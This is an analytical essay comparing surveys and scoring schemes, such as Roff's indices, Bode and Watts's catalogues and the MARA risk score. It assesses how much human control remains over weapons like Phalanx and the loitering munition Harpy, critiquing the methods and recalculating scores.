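These findings are relevant to the choice of target and knowledge of the setting. Boulanin and Verbruggen measured technical autonomy and described how people usually command the machine for each kind of function, but they did not assess whether this human control was sufficient. They recommended that the Geneva experts use case studies to connect the discussion of meaningful human control with how armed forces develop and use real weapons.

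### Roff's dataset and its three indices

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University and the University of Oxford, responded to the ICRC's request for data with a survey funded by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Roff wanted to know which capabilities deployed weapons already had and whether those were autonomous. She collected public information on weapons from the largest manufacturers in the five biggest arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France.

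Under this rule, the sample included many missiles, which SIPRI had excluded, but nothing made only in Israel, Britain or the Netherlands. Harpy, Brimstone and Goalkeeper are therefore outside the sample, though Phalanx could be in it.

Conn, in November 2016, and Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), put the dataset at 284 weapons, but undated slides by Roff and Moyes, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, give 256 "to date". The slides list an article from September 2016 and a conference talk in December, so they are probably no older than the accounts that give 284, and most likely repeat an earlier count. The larger figure is safer to cite, though an outsider would struggle to confirm it since, according to Bode and Watts, the data are no longer available from Arizona State University's website.

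The number of variables also differs by source, from about 20 in Conn's article to 18 in Bode and Watts's description and 15 "key variables" on the slides. Roff coded 14 of those 15 as yes or no and graded the other, fire control, from 0 to 4. She then combined most of the variables into three indices.

| Index | Capabilities that count towards it |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, persisting, navigating, homing |
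| Self-direction | Identifying targets, telling target images apart, ranking targets, acquiring them, and an item labelled "weapon multi" |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing communications automatically, setting goals and planning, changing its own goals, learning |

Each index is a weighted, normalised sum, which for yes-or-no variables can take this form:

I = (w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>)

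Here x is 1 if the weapon has a capability and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight the coder gives that capability. A weapon with every capability in an index scores 1.0. Roff and Moyes intended the scores to show trends and relative differences between capabilities. MARA, a score for the risks of autonomy in a particular weapon, has a more ambitious aim.

Conn reported that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but that few if any had self-determination. Roff saw newer weapons trending towards communications, better target identification and learning, and away from hardware changes.

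The low scores on self-determination are hard to interpret because the index combines the decision to engage, one of the two critical functions, with abilities that hardly any weapon has, such as learning and changing goals. A weapon can therefore score low and still fire without human approval. If all five capabilities had equal weight, a gun that decided by itself when to fire but had none of the other four would score 0.2. The slides do not give the real weights, so its actual score might be higher or lower.

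The dataset measures technical autonomy and contains no judgments about whether weapons are under meaningful human control. None of the 15 variables on the slides records what the operator knows about the area or how long the operator has to stop an attack. Meaningful human control was in the project's title, but Roff worked on it in a separate strand with Richard Moyes of Article 36. Their 2016 briefing paper for delegates listed elements such as predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user and a capacity for timely intervention.

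### What remains for people to do

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, asked whether decades of automation in air defence had changed what armed forces accept as an appropriate role for the human operator. They wrote descriptive entries on 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. The sample contains 11 close-in systems (including Phalanx and Goalkeeper), 11 that defend a wider area, and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. It covers systems from the 1970s to the present and includes products of the main developers of autonomous weapons. They deliberately included weapons that campaigners had considered unproblematic and others that had shot down airliners.

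Each entry in Bode and Watts's survey covers the system's makers, users, history, range, targets and upgrades, and describes which of its functions are automatic. Because Bode and Watts could not observe crews at work, they used response time and the number of targets a system can track and engage at once as proxies for human control. Response time is the number of seconds between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode. They reasoned that a person cannot think through a decision made in a few seconds, or dozens of decisions at once. Reported response times for many of the close-in systems are around six seconds.

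Bode and Watts also adapted Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control. In their version, people are in the loop only if they choose the target themselves or pick from a list that a program suggests. If the program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack, they place the person on the loop, although the usual definition would put that person in the loop. They argue that under time pressure the duty to approve can shrink in practice to a brief chance to veto. That fairly describes what may happen to a hurried crew, but classifying the system this way builds part of their conclusion into the scale.

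The catalogue forms half of the study, and the other half examines accidents, including the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons. The airliner first appeared on its radar at 10.47, and four minutes later the captain decided to fire. He did not know that Aegis had meanwhile automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American naval aircraft that was landing on a carrier. His crew told him that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. A nearby frigate without Aegis, USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain did not authorise an attack.

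The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. Bode and Watts accept that the crew made mistakes, but they blame how people and machine worked together and doubt that better training alone would solve the problem. The case supports them in one respect, since a person decided to fire and having a human in the loop did not guarantee an informed decision. It is weaker evidence about how common such failures are, because Bode and Watts chose cases that had ended badly, and nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly decides not to fire on an airliner.

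From the catalogue and the accidents together, Bode and Watts conclude that in some situations human control over air defences has become "effectively meaningless". They mean two things by this. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed and complexity of the system, and each upgrade has tended to leave them with less to decide. They propose three conditions for meaningful control over a specific targeting decision:

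- The operator understands how the system works and where it is weak.
- The operator understands the situation around it.
- The operator can scrutinise the machine's choice and does not simply trust it.

The operator should also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts drew a conclusion about a trend across air defences, but they did not grade each of the 28 systems against these conditions. Anyone who cites their conclusion against a particular gun also needs evidence about that gun.

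The verdict also depends on giving more weight to the decision at the moment of firing than to earlier planning. Bode and Watts hold that limits on the weapon and its surroundings must not outweigh that decision, and they call control through human–machine interaction the decisive element. Someone who gives more weight to the hours a crew may spend deciding when to allow automatic fire could reach a milder verdict from the same catalogue.

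### From air defences to loitering munitions

A second study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), applied much the same method to 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states. Israeli firms made eight of them and American firms four. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. Some never entered service. The European company MBDA's Fire Shadow was cancelled, and the American Battlehawk seems not to have won enough orders to enter production. Bode and Watts included these cases to show how designs had developed.

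They sorted the weapons by main target. Three attack radars, including Harpy. Counting the names in their table, nine attack armoured vehicles and twelve attack soldiers and unarmoured vehicles, though the table's headings give eight and thirteen. The entries cover range, endurance, launch method, sensors and warhead, with separate entries for autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight. This separation is useful because a manufacturer may call a munition autonomous when it only flies itself to an area and waits there for instructions.

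All 24 loitering munitions seem to have some automatic navigation. For at least eight, manufacturers or other sources describe software that recognises targets or objects. Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as having a person in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off a strike. Fourteen can carry fragmentation warheads for use against people. Early loitering munitions were large weapons for attacking radars. Since about 2010, developers have moved towards smaller ones that infantry can carry and that may be intended for use in towns.

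Bode and Watts judge human control as well as technical autonomy here too, though more cautiously than in the study of air defences. They do not class all 24 as autonomous weapons. Where a person authorises the strike, they say, the weapon does not fit neatly into that class. But they argue that automation appears already to have reduced the quality of control over some targeting decisions, and that control may now be more nominal than meaningful. They cite three concerns:

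- Operators are less certain about when and where a weapon will use force.
- Armed forces use these weapons against people and in populated areas.
- The effects may spread over a wide area and may be indiscriminate.

The catalogue alone does not show that control has declined. Most of its entries record a claim that a person approves the target, and its authors acknowledge that they cannot tell whether anyone uses the autonomous functions a munition may have. They add case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, but it remains uncertain in which mode the munitions were used there. The evidence for the changes in targets and places is stronger. A munition built to find a radar has a narrower target profile than one built to find people, and in a town it is harder to know who or what else might fit the profile.

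PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, had covered some of the same ground in two shorter surveys. The first, in 2017, described 25 weapons, including loitering munitions, unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. The second, a 2021 paper by Daan Kayser, covered ten systems in the air, on land and at sea. It was a joint project with Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. Four of the ten systems were loitering munitions: Drone40, Kargu-2, KUB-BLA and Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of Harpy. According to Bode and Watts, Kayser found that loitering munitions could operate for longer and over larger areas than before and that designers had widened the range of targets. These findings about technical capabilities bear directly on two of the five tests, those on limits of time and area and on choice of target. They describe general trends, and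 Bode and Watts do not report any verdicts on human control for the ten individual weapons.

The table below compares the main surveys and shows how unevenly they cover the weapons that people argue about most.

| Survey | Sample | What it measured | Control verdict | Weapons of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and Verbruggen | 381 military systems, 175 of them armed | Technical autonomy, with a general account of the operator's role | None | Phalanx; Brimstone discussed outside the dataset |
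| Roff's dataset | 284 weapons (256 in one account) | Technical autonomy | None | Phalanx at most |
| Bode and Watts, 2021 | 28 air defence systems | Both | On air defences in general | Phalanx and Goalkeeper |
| Kayser's paper for PAX | 10 systems | Technical autonomy and trends relevant to control | None reported for single weapons | Mini Harpy |
| Bode and Watts, 2023 | 24 loitering munitions | Both | Cautious, on loitering munitions in general | Harpy; Lancet-3 and Switchblade, used in Ukraine |

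The surveys are not fully independent. Bode and Watts drew some of their technical and commercial information from SIPRI and Roff, and all the surveys relied on open sources, often the manufacturers' own descriptions. Two surveys may therefore agree that a weapon can fire by itself only because both used the same manufacturer's description.

### Capabilities instead of weapons

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has discussed weapons in service without judging whether people control them well enough, and it does not appear to have published a survey comparable to SIPRI's. Its work on the subject has mostly concerned concepts and definitions. In a 2014 paper that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite for their own approach, UNIDIR argued for looking at the tasks that a machine performs by itself instead of grading the whole machine. Kerstin Vignard, then UNIDIR's deputy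 head, made the same case to delegates at the 2016 Geneva meeting. In a 2017 primer, UNIDIR mentions weapons already in service only as examples and writes, in a sentence that Bode and Watts quote, that the international discussion "has not been about these sorts of existing, already long deployed systems".

In 2025 Conn, Assaad and Tessier proposed a database that would extend the same idea by cataloguing capabilities instead of whole weapons. It would suit weapons with more than one mode, such as Brimstone, since each mode could have its own entry. New software could also have its own entry, even if the aircraft that carried it had been in service for years. States might find it easier to discuss a general capability than to disclose how one of their missiles works.

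The proposal has not been tested on weapons in service. Its worked example is facial recognition, a capability that a weapon might use. Roff's dataset already comes close to what the three authors want, since each of its variables is a capability and anyone with the data could list all the weapons that have it. But such a list would not be enough to judge control. "Homes on radar signals" could describe a missile that flies for a minute towards a known radar or a munition that circles for hours in search of an unknown one. The two differ in how much the operator knows about the setting and in their limits of time and area, so a database would also have to record how armed forces combine each capability with others and under what restrictions they use it.

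## What does a numerical score say about Harpy and Phalanx?

Roff's indices treated movement, targeting and decision-making separately and did not cover the operator. An earlier paper, *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015), combined human control with range, speed, firepower, sensors and communications to give each weapon a single percentage. Harpy scored 47.1% and Phalanx 35.9%. But both weapons scored 9 for human control, on a scale where 10 means none, so the gap between them comes entirely from other characteristics.

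The five authors worked at four German institutions, and Germany's Foreign Office funded the research. They wanted to help diplomats decide when a weapon is too autonomous and too powerful to field. They treated autonomy as a matter of degree, so they did not need to classify each weapon as either automatic or autonomous.

### How the score works

MARA has fourteen characteristics, which the authors call vectors. Each gets a mark from 1 to 10, and a higher mark always means more risk. The characteristics fall into five groups:

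- Physical (P): how far the weapon's platform can travel, how long it can stay active without maintenance, and how fast it moves.
- Armament (A): how far the weapon reaches, how wide an area it kills in, and how many times it can strike before somebody rearms it.
- Human relevance (H): a single characteristic, the absence of human control. A fully piloted system gets 1. A machine that recognises a target but leaves the choice and the attack to a person gets 5. One that does everything while a person holds a veto gets 8, and one whose operator can only abort the whole mission gets 9.
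- Information processing (I): how much of its surroundings the weapon senses, how many kinds of sensor it has, how well it navigates, and how abstract an order it can carry out.
- Exposure to interference (E): how far away a hacker could be and still attack the weapon's communications, how widely the signal spreads, and how weak the encryption is.

The formula adds up the five groups and then counts three of the characteristics again:

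MARA = P + A + H + I + E + n(H + I<sub>nav</sub> + I<sub>order</sub>)

I<sub>nav</sub> is the mark for navigation, and I<sub>order</sub> is the mark for carrying out abstract orders. The authors consider these two characteristics and human control the most relevant to autonomy. The weight n is a whole number, and they recommend n = 1, which makes each of the three count double. The highest possible score is 140 + 30n, or 170 when n = 1. A weapon's percentage is its score divided by this maximum.

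Dickow and colleagues tentatively suggest that regulators should look more closely at any weapon that scores 50% or more. They call this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary" and leave politicians to set the actual one. Only three of their eleven cases reached 50%: a future American carrier drone whose abilities they extrapolated from a prototype, a hypothetical robot insect that poisons people, and a swarm of those insects.

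### Harpy and Phalanx, line by line

| Characteristic | Harpy | Phalanx | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the platform | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Time active without maintenance | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Speed | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Reach of the weapon | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Kill radius | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Number of strikes | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Absence of human control | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Sensor coverage | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kinds of sensor | 2 | 1 | +1 |
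| Navigation | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Abstractness of orders | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Distance from which the link is open to attack | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| Spread of the signal | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| Weakness of encryption | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Sum of the fourteen marks | 65 | 48 | +17 |
| Extra weight at n = 1 | 15 | 13 | +2 |
| MARA score out of 170 | 80 | 61 | +19 |
| Percentage | 47.1% | 35.9% | +11.2 |

Exposure to interference accounts for 8 of the 19 points between the two weapons, armament for 5, sensing and processing for 3, and physical characteristics for 1. The extra weight adds the last 2 because Harpy can steer itself while Phalanx stays where it is. Harpy scores higher mainly because it has a radio link that someone could attack and a warhead that kills over a wider radius.

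Several of the marks don't fit the paper's own scales or its treatment of other weapons:

- Harpy gets 3 for time active, which means 10 to 60 minutes. The paper also gives it a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, and covering that distance at that speed takes 2.7 hours. The mark should be at least 4.
- Harpy gets 5 for the reach of its weapon, the same as for the range of its platform. But its warhead explodes where the aircraft hits, so the score counts the same 500 km twice. The robot insect, which also has to reach its victim, gets 1.
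- Phalanx gets 3 for the range of its platform, although the gun can't leave its mount and the scale gives immobile systems 1.
- Phalanx gets the worst possible mark for encryption because its data travel as clear text. They travel through a cable, however, as its marks of 1 on the other two exposure lines reflect. Encryption matters much less when nobody can intercept the signal from outside.

Correcting all four, with a 1 for Phalanx's encryption, would give Harpy 77 points (45.3%) and Phalanx 50 (29.4%). Harpy's lead would grow from 19 points to 27 without any change in what people do with either weapon.

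Phalanx's control mark of 9 is also open to question. A 9 means a person can only abort the mission as a whole, while an 8 means the person has a veto. In *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, Alwardt and Krüger (2016) put close-in weapons such as Phalanx at level 3 of their own four-level scale, where people supervise the system and can override or abort what it does. Alwardt also co-authored MARA. That description is closer to an 8 on the MARA scale, but moving Phalanx from 9 to 8 would lower its score by only 2 points. The MARA score therefore changes little with a distinction that matters a great deal to the test of whether somebody can supervise an attack and stop it.

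### Does the extra weight change the result?

A reader who thinks control should count for more can raise n. The table shows the effect on six of the cases, and the last column gives the percentage each approaches as n grows without limit.

| System | n = 1 | n = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future carrier drone | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Eurofighter, a piloted combat aircraft | 48.8% | 45.0% | 23.3% |
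| Harpy | 47.1% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| Reaper, a remotely piloted armed drone | 42.4% | 39.5% | 23.3% |
| Phalanx | 35.9% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Anti-personnel landmine | 24.7% | 27.0% | 40.0% |

Harpy's and Phalanx's scores, as percentages of the maximum, hardly change between n = 1 and n = 2. Harpy scores 65 + 15n and the threshold, half the maximum, is 70 + 15n, so Harpy is 5 points short at every weight. Phalanx scores 48 + 13n, which is further below the threshold, and the gap in points widens as n rises even though its percentage goes up.

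The weight can't take Harpy over the threshold, but small changes to the marks can. If Harpy sent its data unencrypted, its encryption mark would rise from 5 to 10 and its total to 85, which is exactly 50%. A regulator following the threshold would have to look more closely at the unencrypted Harpy but could leave the encrypted one alone, even though people would have the same control over both.

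Even a very large n would not make MARA a measure of human control. At n = 1, the control mark can contribute at most 20 of the 170 points, or about 12%. Raising n increases this share, but never above a third, because n also multiplies the marks for navigation and orders. As n approaches infinity, navigation accounts for all the remaining difference between Harpy and Phalanx.

### A piloted jet above Harpy, a landmine at the bottom

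Dickow and colleagues added the Eurofighter and the landmine as test cases to see whether the formula gave plausible results for systems outside the debate. At the recommended weight, the Eurofighter scores 83 points and Harpy 80. The jet has a pilot and gets the best possible mark for control, but it flies further and faster than Harpy, carries more weapons and sensors, and communicates over longer distances.

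The paper calls the Eurofighter's score synthetic and not significant because the pilot is on board. It says the score would rise far above 50% if the aircraft flew without constant human control. The paper's formula supports this, since changing only the control mark from 1 to 9 would give the Eurofighter 99 points, or 58.2%.

A much smaller change would also bring the Eurofighter to the 50% threshold. The paper gives the jet 1 for control, though it describes the jet's assistance systems as highly advanced and says that most modern weapons have enough assistance technology to get at least 2. With a 2, the Eurofighter would have 85 points and reach the threshold, while Harpy, which attacks radars that nobody has individually chosen, would stay below it.

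At n = 2 the Eurofighter drops below Harpy, which looks more sensible from the standpoint of human control. Phalanx doesn't overtake the Eurofighter until n = 5. The Reaper, whose crew flies it and decides when to fire, also scores above Phalanx at n = 1 and n = 2, but falls below it at n = 3. The order of the weapons therefore depends partly on the value of n, which the paper doesn't derive.

The landmine's score is harder to defend. The mine comes last with 42 points, even though it gets 10 for the absence of human control and 10 for the time it can stay active. It scores low because it doesn't move and has a short reach, a single sensor and no data link. Dickow and colleagues say that the low score doesn't mean the mine is harmless and that international law has banned it for good reasons. The ban binds only the states that have joined the relevant treaty.

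The mine also scores low because it can't tell one target from another. The scale for abstract orders gives 1 to a weapon that acts indiscriminately, 3 to one that recognises a source of radar or heat, and 4 to one that can distinguish friend from foe. This is a reasonable measure of technical sophistication but an odd measure of risk, since a weapon that kills whoever steps on it gets the safest available mark. Being unable to discriminate is also the plainest way to fail the test of target choice. Raising n doesn't help because n multiplies this mark as well, and the mine stays below Phalanx at every weight.

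The marks for exposure have a similar flaw. Dickow and colleagues count a communication link as a danger because an enemy could use it to turn the weapon on its owner's troops or on civilians. That danger is real, but the same link may be the only means of calling off an attack. If an engineer removed Harpy's link, nobody could abort its mission. Its control mark would rise from 9 to 10, which would add 2 points to its total with the extra weight. If its exposure marks fell to 0, like the landmine's, that would subtract 20. The total would then be 62 points, or 36.5%, close to the score of Phalanx, so Harpy would be rated considerably less risky after losing the last means of stopping it.

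### Risk is more than control

Some of these complaints have a good answer, which is that the score was meant to measure risk, not control alone. Risk here combines how much human control remains with how much military potential the weapon has, including its possible effect on international security and stability. By that definition, a fast jet with a load of bombs may well deserve a higher score than a small aircraft with one 32 kg warhead. Someone worried about an arms race would also have more reason to worry about a new carrier drone than about another landmine.

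Militaries keep many of the specifications secret, so the authors often estimated the marks from public information, comparisons with similar systems and discussion among experts. They call their scores disputable, consider eleven cases too few for definite conclusions, and invite other researchers to enter better figures.

These replies don't justify adding everything together. In a sum, a short range can offset a lack of control, or a long range can outweigh excellent control, and the total doesn't show which has happened. A government would need different measures to reduce the risk from a high-scoring piloted jet than from a munition that nobody can recall. There is also a case for multiplying instead of adding, because a lack of control matters more when the weapon can do more damage. In MARA, a lack of control adds the same number of points whether the weapon can kill one person or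 a thousand.

The sum also leaves out much of what the five tests cover. It doesn't depend on what the operator knows about the area or on where the weapon is used, so Phalanx scores 61 both on a warship in open water and on land near a town. In a footnote, Dickow and colleagues suggest adding a characteristic called debugging, which would run from 1 for a million hours of testing to 10 for no systematic testing. This would have provided some evidence of predictability, but none of the published scores include it.

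The threshold has weaker support than the paper claims. The paper argues that 50% is a plausible starting point because no weapon in service reached it, which fits the common understanding that lethal autonomous weapons do not yet exist. But that understanding depends on the definition, and under the American one, which the paper quotes, Phalanx in automatic mode already qualifies as such a weapon. And if one picks a threshold partly because every existing weapon scores below it, Harpy's score below it can't count as evidence that Harpy is acceptable.

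### Slips in the paper

The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik in Berlin, which published the study, doesn't review its working papers, and this one contains several errors. Its summary refers to fifteen characteristics, but the method section and the tables have fourteen. It also gives a 50% score as 90 points at n = 1 and 105 at n = 2, when the correct figures are 85 and 100. The printed figures would be right for fifteen characteristics, so one may have been dropped late in the drafting and some of the sentences that depended on it left unchanged.

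The landmine scores 27.71% in a table and 24.7% in a chart, and only the chart matches its 42 points out of 170. CARACaS, a control system for unmanned boats, has 66 points in one place and 65 in another because the paper uses two different values for its kill radius. The sizes of the boat and insect swarms are also swapped between tables. These errors don't affect the published scores for Harpy and Phalanx or move any case across the threshold, although the single robot insect, at 90 points, would only just reach the mistaken threshold.

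### What became of the idea

Two months after MARA appeared, Alwardt and Krüger proposed a scheme that rates a weapon on three scales and keeps the scores separate instead of adding them up. The scales cover the complexity of the weapon's surroundings (1 to 4), the absence of human control (1 to 4) and the intelligence of the system (1 to 7). Phalanx gets 1, 3 and 4, and the anti-personnel mine gets 1, 4 and 1. They gave no values for Harpy. With separate scores, the mine's simplicity doesn't hide its total lack of human control, and a regulator could flag worrying combinations, such as a simple weapon acting by itself among civilians.

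This is a better basis for judging control, though the example values need revision. Alwardt and Krüger score the mine's surroundings as 1, which means static operation on a battlefield. But a mine that never moves can end up in a civilian environment, which is level 4, if the fighting stops and farmers return. The score of 1 leaves out a risk that the scheme could be used to flag.

In *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen*, an article on arms control, Alwardt and Polle (2018) cited both schemes as ways to group weapons relative to one another if states can't agree on a definition. They saw an advantage in grouping weapons by their actual capabilities and conditions of use, which is more flexible than a fixed definition of autonomy. They did not score any weapons. Nobody else appears to have applied the MARA formula to new weapons or published corrected scores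 for Harpy and Phalanx, although MARA's developers invited others to do so.

In *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*, Trusilo and Burri (2021) tried a different kind of assessment on real machines, using a tool for security robots that Burri and others had designed in 2017. The assessor first checks that the system is a robot and is autonomous enough to be worth assessing, then works through 29 criteria, or 37 if the robot's main purpose includes causing harm. Each criterion gets a weight of low, medium or high and a rating of green, amber, red or grey. The tool doesn't combine the ratings into a total, so a red rating on one criterion stays on the record even if all the others are green.

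Trusilo and Burri applied the tool to four prototypes at a search-and-rescue exercise in July 2020: a walking robot, an excavator, a small helicopter that searches for radioactive material, and a drone called Mobula that catches other drones with a net gun. Only Mobula triggered the eight additional criteria. None of the four was a weapon in service, so the study has no rating to compare with MARA's scores for Harpy and Phalanx.

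Their work also shows why such a rating would be hard to get. They watched the robots in action and interviewed the leaders of the teams that built them, and found that access to the systems was a bigger obstacle than anything about the systems themselves. Developers of advanced security systems were reluctant to discuss the details. An outsider without such access can fill in all fourteen MARA marks from brochures and estimates, but can't learn from them how long a Phalanx crew really has to stop the gun.

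## How much human control remains over Harpy after launch?

With the original Harpy, people make all their decisions before launch, and nobody approves the attack. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has since built related munitions that can send pictures to an operator, who picks the target or calls off the attack. A verdict on "Harpy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the assessor meant.

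Harpy grew out of Israel's experience in Lebanon in 1982. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that Israel had great success there against enemy air defences by combining decoy drones with anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the signals of active radars. Harpy puts the seeker and warhead of such a missile into a small aircraft that can wait in the air for a radar signal. Israel has sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

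### From programming to impact

Harpy launches from a canister on a truck. Before launch, the crew programs a route, an area in which Harpy may attack and the radar signals that count as a target. In some versions, the crew can also rank kinds of radar, so that Harpy looks for a second kind if it can't find the first.

After launch, Harpy flies itself to the area and starts to circle. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the technical entries behind Watts and Bode's study of loitering munitions, lists a radio-frequency seeker as its only sensor (Watts and Bode, 2023). The seeker picks up radar transmissions and compares them with the frequencies that the crew specified. If one matches, Harpy dives at the source and explodes.

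Harpy's seeker detects only transmitters. The original version has no camera, so it cannot detect a school bus beside the antenna and would attack anyway.

If the target radar stops transmitting during the dive, Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. IAI advertises this feature, which keeps the munition from crashing into empty ground. Without a data link, only the enemy's radar crew can stop an attack at the last moment, by switching off the radar.

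Sometimes Harpy finds no radar transmitting. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that most loitering weapons can't be recovered and destroy themselves if they find no target. The mission may still have succeeded, because an air-defence crew that keeps its radar off for fear of a Harpy can't use it to track aircraft.

### Harpy's relatives

| Version | Sensors | What an operator can do after launch |
|---|---|---|
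| Harpy, developed from the 1980s | Radio seeker | Nothing in the basic version; IAI later developed an add-on data link for choosing targets remotely |
| Harop, first shown in 2009 | Day and infrared cameras; accounts differ on whether it can also home on radar | Choose a target on live video and abort the attack |
| Harpy NG, first shown in 2016 | Radio seeker that covers more frequencies | Take part in the attack in one mode, but not in the other |
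| Mini Harpy, first shown in 2019 | Radio seeker and cameras | Inspect and approve a target that the seeker has found, or stop the attack; it also has an autonomous mode |

Harop is the version that people most often confuse with Harpy, partly because some call it Harpy 2. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, says that a person is in the loop for both selecting and engaging targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that it also has a fully autonomous mode, though they think users reserve that mode for attacks on air defences. Watts and Bode list only cameras among its sensors but quote analysts who say that it homes on radars by itself. A munition with only cameras couldn't do that, so either the sensor list is incomplete or the analysts have applied a description of the older Harpy to Harop.

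These differences affect even simple counts. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) wrote in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that Harpy appeared to be the only loitering munition in service. They used the term for weapons that people launch without a particular target in mind. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found four operational loitering weapons, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack a target fully autonomously: Harpy, Harop, Harpy NG and Orbiter 1K. They counted any weapon with a fully autonomous mode, even if it also had a mode that used an operator.

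An operator link adds human control, but it can also weaken control by widening the range of targets. The original Harpy can attack only something that transmits like a radar. Harop's cameras let its operator attack vehicles, guns and buildings, and IAI has promoted it for a wider set of targets, including some in towns. The operator can stop a bad attack, but preventing one also depends far more on the operator, because Harop can target almost anything.

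### From the last decision to the strike

Scharre and Horowitz, then both at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, compared Harpy with HARM, an American high-speed anti-radiation missile. For Harpy, they used a maximum range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, the same figures that Dickow and colleagues used for their risk score:

500 km ÷ 185 km/h ≈ 2.7 hours

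HARM has a maximum range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h:

90 km ÷ 1,200 km/h = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes

Harpy can therefore stay in the air about 36 times as long. Scharre and Horowitz call 2.7 hours a minimum, since an aircraft that flies more slowly takes longer to cover the same distance. That is the length of a full flight, but Harpy can strike at any point after it reaches its search area. If the area begins 100 km from the launcher, Harpy gets there in about 32 minutes at top speed. For more than two hours after that, until it runs out of fuel, it may attack any matching radar that switches on.

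A lorry driving at 40 km/h covers 3 km during the longest HARM flight and 108 km in 2.7 hours. The HARM pilot needs to know what is near the radar now and what could arrive within a few minutes. Harpy's crew would need to know about everything within an hour or two's drive of anywhere in the search area that a radar might be.

The gap may be longer still. Watts and Bode cite IAI's website for a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours. These figures can't mean the same thing as the older ones, because an aircraft flying at 185 km/h for nine hours covers 1,665 km. The 200 km is presumably the distance from the launcher at which the munition can operate. The nine-hour figure could well describe a newer model than the 2.7-hour figure, though both are called Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen give nine hours for Harpy NG. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper 2019), a report for PAX, also gives nine hours,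 but with a 15 kg warhead, less than half the 32 kg in Dickow and colleagues' paper.

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish Harpy from a homing missile such as HARM by its longer flight time and larger search area, which change the user's role. Harpy's seeker need not be more sophisticated. A HARM fired with no known radar in front of it will probably run out of fuel and miss, so the pilot has to find a target first. Because Harpy flies longer, its crew can launch before finding a target and leave the search to the munition, which removes a practical reason for a person to choose the target.

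Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, likens anti-radar loitering munitions to airborne mines, since both wait for something that fits a set of characteristics. Harpy differs from a mine in how long it waits, because it stays in the air for hours and a mine can last for decades. Its launchers also know less about where it is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people who lay a mine by hand know its location, even if they don't know what will set it off, while those who launch a Harpy know only the general area it is in.

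### The five tests

These results are for the original Harpy without a data link.

**Choice of target.** The crew chooses the kind of radar to attack, but nobody chooses the individual radar. Because air-defence radars are military by nature, Harpy passes this criterion if the crew's list of radar types is narrow. A list of only broad frequency bands might also match civilian radars that use the same bands. Including the finer pattern of each signal would make the list safer. The result therefore depends on the quality of the intelligence behind the list as well as on the seeker.

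After launch, the crew knows only what it knew about the setting beforehand. The munition detects whether a matching transmitter is active, but nothing about the surroundings. The crew's earlier information may be good enough over empty desert or a closed military zone, but over farmland or a town, Harpy fails the criterion of knowledge of the setting.

**Limits of time and area.** The crew sets the search area and the fuel supply limits the flight time, but these limits can be very wide. A crew that confines the search to one valley for half an hour meets this criterion much more clearly than one that lets Harpy search for its full flight time.

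**Ability to supervise and stop.** Harpy clearly fails this criterion because nobody watches the attack or can halt it. The result could be different with the add-on link, or with a newer version in its operator-controlled mode, if the link survives enemy jamming.

Harpy follows fixed rules, but its crew can't be sure which signals it will meet, and an opponent who knows the rules can exploit them. Atherton cites a UNIDIR report that found misleading data could divert an autonomous weapon, and he suggests that an enemy might send a loitering munition back towards its launch site. Responsibility is simpler to assign. No operator makes decisions after launch, so it falls on the commander who approved the area, the signal list and the launch.

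Harpy thus fails one test whatever the crew does. It can pass the other four only if the crew keeps the signal list and the search area narrow and knows who else is in that area.

### What the assessors say about control

None of the main assessors gives Harpy a plain pass or fail. Scharre and Horowitz come closest, describing the human as "out of the loop" for selecting targets in the original version. Dickow and colleagues assumed that an operator could at least abort Harpy's whole mission. Both may be right, but about different configurations, since IAI did develop a data link for Harpy.

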